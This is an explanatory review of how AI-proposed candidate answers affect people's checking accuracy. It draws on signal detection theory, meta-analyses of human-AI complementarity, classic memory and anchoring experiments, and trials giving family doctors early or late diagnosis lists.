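# Recognition versus recall: when AI-generated candidates help people check answers

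## What it means to recall, to recognise and to check

Recall is producing an answer from memory or reasoning without seeing it first. Recognition is judging whether something you see is the answer you are looking for. Someone who cannot say who directed *Casablanca* may still pick Michael Curtiz from a list that also includes John Huston, Billy Wilder and Frank Capra. Many AI systems now use this difference by proposing a diagnosis, a label for a photograph or a suspected bug in a program, which a person then accepts or rejects. Such a proposal is a candidate, meaning a possible answer, or a possible flaw in an answer, that a person has to judge. People who judge candidates are sometimes more accurate than people working alone, but sometimes they adopt the machine's mistakes.

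A long-standing explanation for why recognition is easier than recall is that recall takes two steps. People search their memory for possible answers and then decide whether what comes up is right, whereas recognition needs only the decision. This explanation is incomplete, since people sometimes recall a word they have just failed to recognise. A list of four options also lets people guess correctly by chance. If 40% of a group can name the director and the rest pick at random, about 55% will choose Curtiz, even though the list has helped nobody remember him.

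In memory research, recognition has the narrower meaning of judging whether one has met an item before. Verification means judging whether a proposed answer is correct, by any means, including looking up the film's credits. The two judgements can differ. Huston directed Humphrey Bogart in *The Maltese Falcon*, a year before *Casablanca*, so a film-goer who sees Huston's name on the list has good reason to find it familiar, even though it is the wrong answer. Psychologists distinguish this feeling of familiarity from recollection, in which details of the earlier encounter come back. Recollecting the other film would let her reject his name, but familiarity alone would not, and a false candidate from an AI system can easily feel familiar.

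How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on the task and the available evidence. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. A proposed diagnosis has no such quick proof, so a doctor who wants to check it properly may have to take the history, read the scan and weigh the alternatives, which is most of the work of diagnosing. When people choose from a list, their success is also limited by its coverage, meaning how often the options include the right answer, because they can't pick an answer that isn't there.

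Seeing a candidate can also affect a person's judgment through anchoring, in which a value or answer seen first pulls the later judgment towards it. This can happen even when people reject the candidate. Someone who hears "Huston" and says no may go on to think only of other directors who worked with Bogart. Over-reliance is defined by its outcome, and occurs when a person accepts wrong AI output on a case she would have got right alone. Anchoring can cause it. A deliberate policy of trusting a system that is usually right will also cause some over-reliance, but may still be sensible. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right.

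### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker who says yes to nearly everything will accept nearly every right candidate, but she will also accept nearly every wrong one, so the first result alone doesn't show skill. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a checker's skill from her readiness to say yes. In this theory, each candidate gives the checker some amount of evidence in its favour. Right candidates give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for right and wrong candidates overlap. Her readiness to say yes depends on her criterion, the amount of evidence she wants before she accepts. Her skill, called sensitivity, is the distance between the two curves, and moving the criterion does not change it.

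Let H be the share of right candidates that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones that she accepts. Sensitivity (written d′, "d-prime") and criterion (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d′ of zero means that she accepts wrong candidates as often as right ones. A negative c means that she leans towards yes, a positive c that she leans towards no. (The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Where they aren't, a mere shift of criterion can look like a change in sensitivity.)

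A checker with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Some months later, her H has risen to 0.93 and her F to 0.31, so her d′ is still about 2 but her c has dropped to about −0.5. She accepts more suggestions but is no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Anyone who tracked only how many correct suggestions she accepted would have recorded an improvement.

The shift to a laxer criterion improves her accuracy only if enough of the candidates are right. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong candidate gives the right answer, her accuracy falls from 84% to 81% if half the candidates are right, but rises to about 88% if 80% are right.

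In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them. Some worked alone, some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time (with or without extra material), and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. Compared with working alone, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, while the tools made no significant difference. The people who got recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the training phase and the test, which is why Benk and Miller call the recommendation a "moving anchor".

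Their H counts themes that people detected, whatever the AI had recommended, so the shift is towards saying "the theme is there" and only indirectly towards accepting advice. Each person did 20 trials, ten of them in the test phase. A d′ from so few trials is noisy, so the study could have missed a modest loss or gain in sensitivity. They also conclude that expertise gives no protection, but they tested lay people who happened to know more or less about the task. The main result still shows that a study that reports only accuracy can miss a change in which errors people make.

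Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the AI's error as the signal and ask how well people detect it and how readily they report it. This uses the same theory but swaps signal and noise. A given checker's d′ stays the same, but c changes sign, because the more readily a person accepts candidates, the less readily they report errors.

### What a candidate gains and what it costs

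Sensitivity and criterion describe the checker. To decide whether to show her candidates at all, one also needs to know how often the AI is right. Call that share q. Let G be the accuracy, in percentage points, that people gain over working alone on the cases where the AI is right, and L the accuracy they lose on the cases where it is wrong. The net change is

qG − (1 − q)L

and it is zero when q equals L/(G + L), the break-even share. With G = 15 and L = 20, break-even is 20/35, or 57%. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, people gain 8 points overall. If it is right in half, they lose 2.5.

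The same formula applies to the checker who drifted from c = 0 to c = −0.5, with her accuracy before the drift as the baseline. The drift raised her accuracy by 9 percentage points on right candidates and lowered it by 15 on wrong ones, so it improves her overall accuracy when more than 62.5% of candidates are right.

How well people do alone limits both G and L. If people unaided get 90% of the AI's right cases right, G cannot exceed 10 points. If they would fail on most of the AI's wrong cases anyway, L is small. The value of q must be the AI's accuracy on the cases that reach the person. A system that handles easy cases itself and passes on the hard ones may be very accurate overall but inaccurate on the cases people check. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy do different amounts of harm. For such cases, the same formula works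 if G and L are measured in harm instead of percentage points.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. The paper compared people with AI advice, people without it, and a scheme in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When the AI was right, the scheme beat unaided people by 15.9 points and advised people by 10.4, so advice must have raised accuracy by about 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the scheme did 17.2 points worse than unaided people and 11.9 worse than advised people, so advice must have lowered accuracy by about 5.3 points. Advice therefore helps overall if the AI is right more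 than about 49% of the time. At 77%, the net gain is roughly 3 points, which is small for an adviser that is right so often.

Berger and colleagues computed H and F only for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. This is the right way to do it, because accepting an answer one would have given anyway gains nothing. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and people accepted its answer in 34% of those (H). It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of all cases, and people accepted its answer in 20% of those (F). Feeding these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of only about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.6, which means they leaned towards ignoring both.

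In accuracy terms, under-reliance cost about 14 points and over-reliance less than 3. That is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about people deferring to machines. But in six of the ten datasets people had already answered the same cases themselves before they saw the advice, and having committed to an answer may well make people stubborn. (These rates also imply a net gain of about 4.5 points where the subtraction gave 3. Part of the reason may be that in the other four datasets the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing separate groups.)

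The second person in the alternative scheme sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, twice the rate at which advised people switched to its answer. But the second person also sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard, and a fresh human opinion is a poor safeguard in those cases.

### Beating the person, or beating both

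On those averages, a person who had given way to the AI at every disagreement would have gained 21 points and lost 13, a net gain of 8. That is better than the advised people did, but the final answers would have been the same as the AI's answers without the person.

"AI helps people" can mean that a person with AI does better than the person alone, which is usually called augmentation. It can also mean that the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity, or synergy. Augmentation is a fair standard where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the machine. Where the machine could do the job unattended, accuracy is a reason to keep the person only if the pair achieves complementarity.

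Complementarity gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. The checker with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 ends up right in 84% of yes-or-no cases however good the AI is. She therefore improves on an AI that is right 80% of the time but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time. With her laxer criterion, she improves on the AI until it is right about 91% of the time. In theory she could still help a little beyond that by rejecting only the most glaring mistakes, but she would have to know roughly how good the AI is and reject its answers less readily the better it is.

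She also needs something the AI lacks. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace complementarity to two sources. One is different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an image classifier has only the pixels. The other is a different ability to process the same information, so that the human and the AI make different mistakes. They also observe that researchers have rarely seen complementarity in practice.

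The best-known count of how rarely this happens comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or pooled statistical analysis of earlier studies. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

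The human-AI combination did better than the human alone, with g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Results varied widely around the second average. Among the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the combination outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%), counting even slight leads. Such complementarity is thus fairly common in these experiments, but less likely than not when nothing else is known about the case.

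Whether combining a human with an AI helped depended on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still 4 points below the AI alone. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI, which fits the results on both tasks.

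The kind of task mattered too. Decisions among fixed options, which resemble checking, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human then made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

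Most of those systems predate the spread of large language models. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis restricted to generative AI, which they keep up to date by using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The combination of human and AI beat the human alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Leaving out outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better on both measures in experiments where people and AI handled separate parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that the division of labour was the cause.

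The pattern has held as the technology has changed, but there is one large gap in the evidence. Of the 451 experiments behind the comparison with humans alone, only 54 contributed to the comparison with the better partner, because most had never tested the AI by itself. Experiments without that test can show that people do better with a candidate answer, but not whether their checking improved on the candidate, which is what matters for anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems by having people check their work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, all working at Google DeepMind at the time of the research) accordingly makes complementarity the goal for such supervision, including when the AI outperforms human experts. In the earlier meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

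## Laboratory experiments on recall, recognition and anchoring

Psychologists call the two-step account of recall generate-recognize theory. In this theory, the second step of recall is the same check that people make in a recognition test.

Suppose someone is trying to remember the words on a list. She generates each word with probability g and, once she has it, recognises it with probability r. She then recalls it with probability g × r, which can't be larger than r. With g = 0.7 and r = 0.8, she would recall 56% of the words but recognise 80% of them. The theory also makes the stricter prediction that she should recognise every word she recalls, because she has already recognised it in order to recall it.

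This theory doesn't account for the fact that r depends on how the candidate reaches the person. If r stayed fixed, people could only gain from a machine that always supplied the right candidate, because it would raise g to 1.

The theory had some successes. People recall common words better than rare ones, yet they recognise rare words better than common ones. The theory's two steps explain this easily, since a common word comes to mind readily but is hard to place on one particular list. Michael Watkins and John Gardiner reviewed the theory's record in *An Appreciation of Generate-Recognize Theory of Recall* (1979), when the theory was already in serious difficulty.

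### Recalling what one cannot recognise

The difficulty began with experiments by the psychologist Endel Tulving. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen students learned 48 pairs of words and then took a recognition test on the second word of each pair. Even with unlimited time, they sometimes failed to recognise words that they could recall.

Tulving and Donald Thomson used this oddity to test the theory directly in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). *Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001) describes the procedure, which has four phases. In the first, participants studied pairs such as *whisky–WATER*. They had to learn the capitalised word, but the experimenters mentioned that the other word might help them later. The two words were only weakly associated, and *whisky* made people more likely to think of water as a drink.

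In the second phase, participants saw a new cue, *lake*, which is strongly associated with a different kind of water. They wrote down six words it brought to mind, often including *water*. In the third phase, they circled any words on their own lists that they remembered studying. Finally, they got the original cue, *whisky*, and tried to recall its partner. Psychologists call this cued recall, as opposed to free recall, where people get no cue.

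Participants circled only 24% of the studied words that they had generated. In the last phase they recalled 63% of the whole list, so the two percentages have different bases. People often failed to recognize the right answer in their own handwriting, yet many of them produced it a few minutes later from a weak cue. Generate-recognize theory in its simple form cannot explain this.

Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if the information in it became part of the memory when the memory formed. This is the encoding specificity principle. *Lake* was a poor cue for *water* because people had stored *water* with *whisky*, however strongly lakes and water go together in general. Even the word *water* was a poor cue when people read it as something to swim in, because they had stored it as something that goes with whisky. In a 1970 paper, Thomson and Tulving recount how a reviewer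 of earlier work along these lines had doubted that the researchers could really mean that a person's history before the experiment was no use in prompting recall.

A weakness of the principle is that researchers usually infer that a cue matched the memory from the fact that it worked. Hannon and Craik tried to establish the match in advance. They had judges rate whether pairs of words were similar or opposite in meaning, and predicted that people would recognise a word more often when the study cue and the later cue were related to it in the same way. In their first experiment, with usable data from 60 people, recognition was 46% and 53% for the two matching combinations and 32% and 46% for the two mismatched ones. The 32% fit their prediction, but the 46% for the other mismatched combination did not. They suggested that recognition also depends on how richly the study cue makes people think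 about the word. Recognition was lowest overall for words studied with an unrelated cue, at 27% and 36%.

All of those figures are low, but they are hit rates, and a low hit rate can come from caution as well as from poor sensitivity. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, also recorded false alarms. In their first experiment, 61 students studied 24 words. On each of 48 trials they then typed a word, a studied one if they could, and immediately marked it as "old" (studied) or "new". Some students saw a cue on every trial. Half of the cues were strongly associated with studied words and half with words that had not been on the list. The other students saw no cues.

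Of the words students produced with cues, they marked 22% of the studied ones as new and 13% of the unstudied ones as old. Without cues, the rates were 7% and 6%. Those averages give a d′ of about 1.9 with cues and 3.0 without, so students with cues were worse at telling studied words from unstudied ones, not just more cautious. A strong cue will bring its associate to mind whether or not it was on the list, so the fact that a word came to mind is poor evidence that it was studied.

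The cues led students to produce more of the studied words. But the number that they both produced and recognised as ones they had studied was not significantly higher than without cues.

### What survives of the theory

Defenders of generate-recognize theory replied that *water* has several entries in memory, one for each shade of meaning, and that a recognition test may access one entry and a recall test another. If so, a word with a single meaning should not show recognition failure, because it has only one entry. Tulving and Watkins tried words with one dictionary meaning, such as *cactus* and *handshake*, and still found recognition failure. But even these words may have several shades of meaning, since there is more than one kind of handshake.

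*Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (Muter, 1978) showed that recognition failure extends to general knowledge, where there is no list to study. In the experiment, 54 people first marked which surnames they recognised as famous and then recalled famous surnames from cues. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled.

*Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984) tested how often people failed to recognize famous names that they could later recall. Half of the famous names were common surnames, such as Cooper, and half belonged to only one person a student in Toronto was likely to have heard of, such as Kierkegaard. Twenty-four students circled the famous names on a sheet of 96, then filled in surnames from prompts like "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*". Among the names they later recalled, they had failed to circle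 35% of the common ones and 1.4% of the unique ones. The latter figure represents just two failures, one for Atatürk and one for Curie.

A formula that Tulving and Sandor Wiseman had fitted to 40 conditions from 12 experiments shows how far out of line this is. Let P(Rn) be the share of all the words that people recognise, and P(Rn | Rc) the share that they recognise among those they recall. Then

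P(Rn | Rc) = P(Rn) + 0.5[P(Rn) − P(Rn)²]

The left-hand side would be 1 if recall always included a successful recognition check, and P(Rn) if recall and recognition were independent. The formula puts it only a little above P(Rn). Muter's students recognised 47% of the unique names, so the formula predicts that they would recognise 60% of the unique names they recalled, but they recognised 98.6%. For the common names, it predicts 58%, and they recognised 65%.

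That exception is striking but may be narrow, since Nilsson, Law and Tulving later found recognition failure with unique names as well, in *Recognition Failure of Recallable Unique Names* (1988). Ambiguity also led Muter's students to make errors in both directions. They wrongly circled 15% of the common names that belonged to nobody famous, compared with 5% of the rare ones.

A looser theory remains, in which generating candidates and checking them is one of several ways to recall. It fits best when the cue is a category. A person trying to remember which birds were on a list can run through the birds she knows and stop at those that seem right. Sorting the words into categories beforehand helps people generate candidates, while solving an anagram of each word helps people check them. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) describe a similar division for free recall, where links between the words guide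 the search for candidates and details of each word help people tell listed words from others. They consider the generate-and-check approach viable with suitable modifications.

One such modification was to assume that people sometimes skip checking the words they generate. If they do, common words, which come to mind easily, should have a bigger advantage in ordinary recall than in a test that makes people check every word. *Generate sometimes recognize sometimes not* reports the opposite, and takes the result to mean that people can also retrieve a memory directly, without first generating candidates.

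### False and distracting options

Besides failing to recognise right answers, people can recognise things that were never there. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived a procedure that James Deese had devised in 1959. Participants studied lists of 12 words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, that were all associates of one missing word, here *sleep*. They recalled the missing word 40% of the time and later recognised it with high confidence. In a second experiment with more lists, false recall rose to 55%, and participants accepted the missing words on the recognition test about as often as words they had studied.

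People are more likely to falsely recognise a word when it is close in meaning to the words they studied. In an experiment in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, people accepted 58% of the central words missing from the lists, but only 16% of words weakly related to the lists. Those who had generated the studied words accepted fewer false ones than those who had only read them (32% against 43% on average). The reason is less clear. Generating the words slightly reduced the memory evidence for the false ones and slightly increased people's scrutiny at the test, but neither difference was significant.

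Correct options can also make recall harder. In Roediger's *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, participants studied lists of words in categories and then tried to recall them from the category names. Some participants also saw a few of the listed words as extra cues, and they recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who saw only the category names. Roediger's explanation is that showing some words strengthens their link to the category at the expense of the others. If the same happens with AI suggestions, a short list of sensible candidates could make a missing one harder to think of, and this would do the most harm when the list's coverage is poor.

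Wrong options on a test can also affect the answers people give later. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (2005), Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked for the same facts without options, warning them not to guess. Taking the first test helped students give right answers, but it also led them to give some of its wrong options as answers. When the first test had offered more wrong options, students gave more of them as answers and the benefit was smaller.

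The same procedure produced both the gain and the loss, and the gain was larger. In *Feedback Enhances the Positive Effects and Reduces the Negative Effects of Multiple-Choice Testing* (2008), Andrew Butler and Roediger found that telling students the right answers, either immediately or after a delay, increased the share of right answers on a later test and reduced how often students answered with wrong options from the multiple-choice test. Students in a course can usually get such feedback, but people who check AI output on hard questions may never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

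### Anchoring

A number can influence people's estimates even when nobody has offered it as an answer. The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their participants. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

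Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65, people consider whether it might be about 65, which brings to mind knowledge that fits. That knowledge is still fresh when they make their own estimate. It should therefore matter less if the second question is about something else, and the experiments supported this. For instance, a comparison involving the height of the Brandenburg Gate had less influence on estimates of its width than on estimates of its height.

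If the harm comes from one-sided evidence, then thinking of evidence for the other side should undo some of it. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this remedy, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", on German car mechanics and dealers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). An experimenter brought in an old car, suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked for the expert's own valuation. Experts given the high figure valued the car about 1,000 marks higher than those given the low one. When the experimenter first asked for arguments against the suggested price, the gap shrank to about 350 marks.

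The basic anchoring effect has replicated very well. Richard Klein and colleagues included four anchoring questions in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and found larger effects than the original study had. Evidence for selective accessibility has replicated less well. One of the theory's main supports was a finding that people who had just compared the average price of a car with a high figure were quicker to identify the names of expensive makes. Adam Harris and colleagues could not reproduce this finding in *Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring* (2019). Thinking about contrary evidence could still help under other accounts of anchoring, but the remedy has lost some of its theoretical support.

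The wheel differs from an AI system in that its number carried no information, so any movement towards it was a mistake. A suggestion from a system that is usually right is evidence, and a sensible checker should move towards it to some extent. The size of the movement therefore doesn't show whether candidates do harm. (The "moving anchor" of Benk and Miller is something else again, a shift in criterion.)

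### One's own answers and the machine's

An obvious precaution is to have people work out an answer before they see one. There is strong evidence that this helps memory. In the first experiment in *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978), 24 students went through 100 cards. Half of the students read pairs such as *rapid–fast*. The other half saw *rapid–f* and had to produce the synonym themselves, so both groups said the same words aloud. On a test with three options per item, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right.

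The effect appeared with opposites, categories, associations and rhymes as well as synonyms, and it did not depend on whether students expected a test. In a further experiment, producing a word improved students' memory for that word but not for the word that had prompted it. A general boost in attention would have improved memory for both.

The size of the generation effect varies with the material and the test. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* reports figures from three meta-analyses. Two found the smallest effects in free recall (0.32 and 0.78 standard deviations) and larger ones in cued recall or recognition. The third, which dealt with generating text, found the largest effect in free recall (0.60) and none on tasks such as verifying statements, though only five of its results came from such tasks. Generating an answer also carries the risk of getting it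 wrong. In an experiment in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, participants remembered 59% of generated words and 51% of read ones, but they had generated the intended word only 77% of the time.

People are less good at remembering which answers were their own. Slamecka and Graf had twelve students generate some words and read others, then say whether they had generated or read each word they recognised. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Memory for where something came from is called source memory, and it is hard with an AI chatbot because the chatbot's text can look much like the user's own.

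Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people propose five short solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each solution. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and, separately, for half of the sentences, pasting in its output. A week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with others that were new to them. They said whether they had worked on each one and, if so, whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with AI support.

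Based on the study's statistical model, participants correctly named the source of an idea 92% of the time when both the idea and the sentence were their own, and 79% of the time when both came from the AI. Accuracy fell to 64% when the idea was their own but the AI had written the sentence, and to 38%, well below chance, when the idea was the AI's but they had written the sentence. Since there were only two possible answers, they claimed about six in ten of those AI ideas as their own. They also overestimated their accuracy.

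People seem to have judged the idea by the sentence, perhaps partly because the test showed them the sentence and not the idea. They also made mistakes with the new sentences. Participants wrongly remembered working on 18% of those about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had put a proper name in each of the latter to make it distinctive. As with the missing word *sleep*, being on the right topic was enough to make something seem familiar.

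If a checker expands on a machine's suggestion in her own words and some days later remembers it as her own conclusion, she risks counting one opinion twice, because she and the machine will seem to have reached it separately. The study didn't test this directly, but a written record of who proposed what, and when, would guard against it and take little effort to keep.

### From memory tests to checking

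Participants in the memory experiments had to decide from memory alone whether a word had been on the list. Someone checking an AI system's answer can usually open the patient's file, run the program or read the source that the answer cites. Tulving and Thomson's participants failed to recognize 76% of the studied words they had generated, but because of this difference, the figure doesn't predict how often a doctor would overlook a correct diagnosis. When the doctor can consult the evidence, it also matters less whether the candidate fits the way she first learned about the subject.

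The advantage lasts only while the checker compares the answer with the evidence. Under time pressure, or when the evidence is long and technical, she may rely instead on whether the answer seems right. In the experiments on false recognition, the most effective lures were close in meaning to the truth, as a language model's wrong answers often are. A checker who accepts 58% of near misses and 16% of distant ones would look very competent in a trial that planted only crude errors.

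Looking things up doesn't remove anchoring either, because the candidate can influence what a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who has just read that a program fails because of a faulty loop will probably start with the loop. This is selective accessibility in the search for evidence rather than in memory, and "consider the opposite" would then apply to where reviewers look as well as what they think. The car experts only had to name a reason against the price, whereas a reviewer can remove the loop and check whether the program still fails.

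The laboratory results give less guidance on when to show the candidate. A person who answers before seeing it forms a judgment that the machine hasn't influenced, and she is more likely to remember her answer. But she may also generate a wrong answer and then defend it, which may partly explain why people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled ignored so much good advice. Experiments with word lists can't show which effect is larger for a doctor seeing a patient.

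## Family doctors given a list of diagnoses early or late

Two trials gave family doctors a list of possible diagnoses either before they had asked the patient anything or after they had settled on an answer. The first involved 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the trial with 150 family doctors in Greece.

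Each English GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, working on a computer while on the phone to a researcher. After reading a short description, the GP could ask about the patient's history, examination or test results, and the researcher put the answers on her screen. In every case, a more common illness than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms, such as irritable bowel syndrome in a patient with ovarian cancer.

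The researchers randomly divided the GPs into three groups. One group worked without a list. The early group saw a list straight after the description, for at least 20 seconds, and had to confirm that they had read it before asking any questions. The late group asked their questions, entered a diagnosis and a plan for the patient, and only then saw a list. They could then ask more questions or change their answers.

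The lists came from DXplain, a program that suggests diagnoses. The researchers gave it the patient's age, sex, medical history and complaint, and two GPs checked its output. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order and always included the right one. For the late group, the researchers removed diagnoses that a GP's own questions had given her reason to discount, which should have left the right one in place. As far as one can tell, then, both groups' lists included the right diagnosis, and the main difference was when the doctors saw it. But the late group also committed to a diagnosis in writing before seeing the list, so the design can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of that commitment.

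The list did not show which diagnosis was right, and a GP choosing from it at random would have been correct about 6% of the time. Unlike an AI system that names one answer, the list gave GPs no single suggestion to defer to.

GPs made the right diagnosis in 63% of cases without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The early list therefore led to about one extra right diagnosis in every 17 cases. The researchers compared the groups by their odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. These odds were 0.63/0.37, or 1.70, without a list and 0.69/0.31, or 2.23, with the early list. The odds ratio was 2.23/1.70, or 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), where 1 would mean no difference.

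The odds ratio for the late list was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is consistent with no benefit or with a benefit as large as the early list's. These tests compared each list with no list. The gap between 69% and 65% is too small for the English trial alone to show that an early list is better than a late one.

In Greece, the early list had an odds ratio of 1.67 (1.21 to 2.31) for a correct diagnosis. Pooling the two trials gives 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67), which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 63% to about 70%. In both countries, doctors in the late group rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the list, even though the right answer was on it.

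Even with the early list, the English GPs were wrong in 31% of cases. Generate-recognize theory provides a rough interpretation. If the list only brought the right diagnosis to mind, then GPs accept the right diagnosis 69% of the time once they have thought of it. Their unaided accuracy of 63% would mean that they already thought of it in 63/69, or 91%, of cases, and that most of their errors came from judging it wrongly. But in that case the late list should also have raised accuracy to 69%. If its smaller effect is real, doctors judge a diagnosis differently depending on when they encounter it.

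### First impressions

The researchers' explanation starts from a 1970s finding that doctors form one or a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient. These hypotheses influence what the doctor asks and how she interprets the replies. If she suspects a chest infection, she may never ask the questions that would point to a blood clot in the lung, or may explain away a sign of one. An early list can add the clot to her hypotheses before this happens, whereas she sees a late list only after gathering and interpreting the evidence with the infection in mind.

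There is direct evidence that doctors' early hypotheses affect their diagnoses. Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, in *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, asked 90 British family doctors to think aloud during simulated consultations. Some patients had subtle indications of cancer but none of the usual alarm symptoms. When doctors mentioned cancer before asking their first question, they included it in their diagnosis in 62% of consultations, compared with 25% when they didn't.

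Doctors who mentioned cancer also asked more questions about it, which accounted for 29% of the association. Kostopoulou and colleagues think that much of the rest came from how doctors interpreted the answers, though they did not measure this. Nobody assigned the first impressions at random, so some of the association may simply reflect that certain doctors are more alert to cancer throughout. (In another 85 instances, doctors said too little for anyone to tell what they suspected. Counting all of those as "cancer not mentioned" cuts the odds ratio from 4.9 to 2.4.)

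The English trial only partly supports the explanation. GPs given the list early did not ask more questions or take longer than the others. If the list changed how they searched for information, it must have changed which questions they asked.

### Actors as patients

The researchers then built the early list into GPs' patient-record software and tested it in mock consultations with actors as patients. Thirty-four London GPs saw six patients with their usual software and, on a later day, six others with the new system. As soon as a GP entered the patient's complaint, a list of 16 to 22 diagnoses appeared, grouped by how common they were, and the order changed as the GP entered symptoms.

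The share of correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58% (odds ratio 1.41, 1.13 to 1.77). Including the alternatives that GPs recorded beside their main diagnosis, it rose from 59% to 68%. Consultations were not significantly longer, GPs did not order significantly more tests, and the actors were about as satisfied as before.

The GPs always used the system in their second session, so they may have improved with practice. The researchers found no significant trend in accuracy within either session, but they estimated that the odds of a right diagnosis rose by 10% per patient in the first session and 13% in the second. If a 10% rise per patient continued across six patients, it would multiply the odds by about 1.8, which is more than the whole effect credited to the system. Besides showing a list, the system displayed the symptoms of each disease and got GPs to record findings during the consultation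 instead of afterwards. The simulation shows that an early list can fit into a realistic ten-minute appointment, but the two trials are stronger evidence that the list itself improves accuracy.

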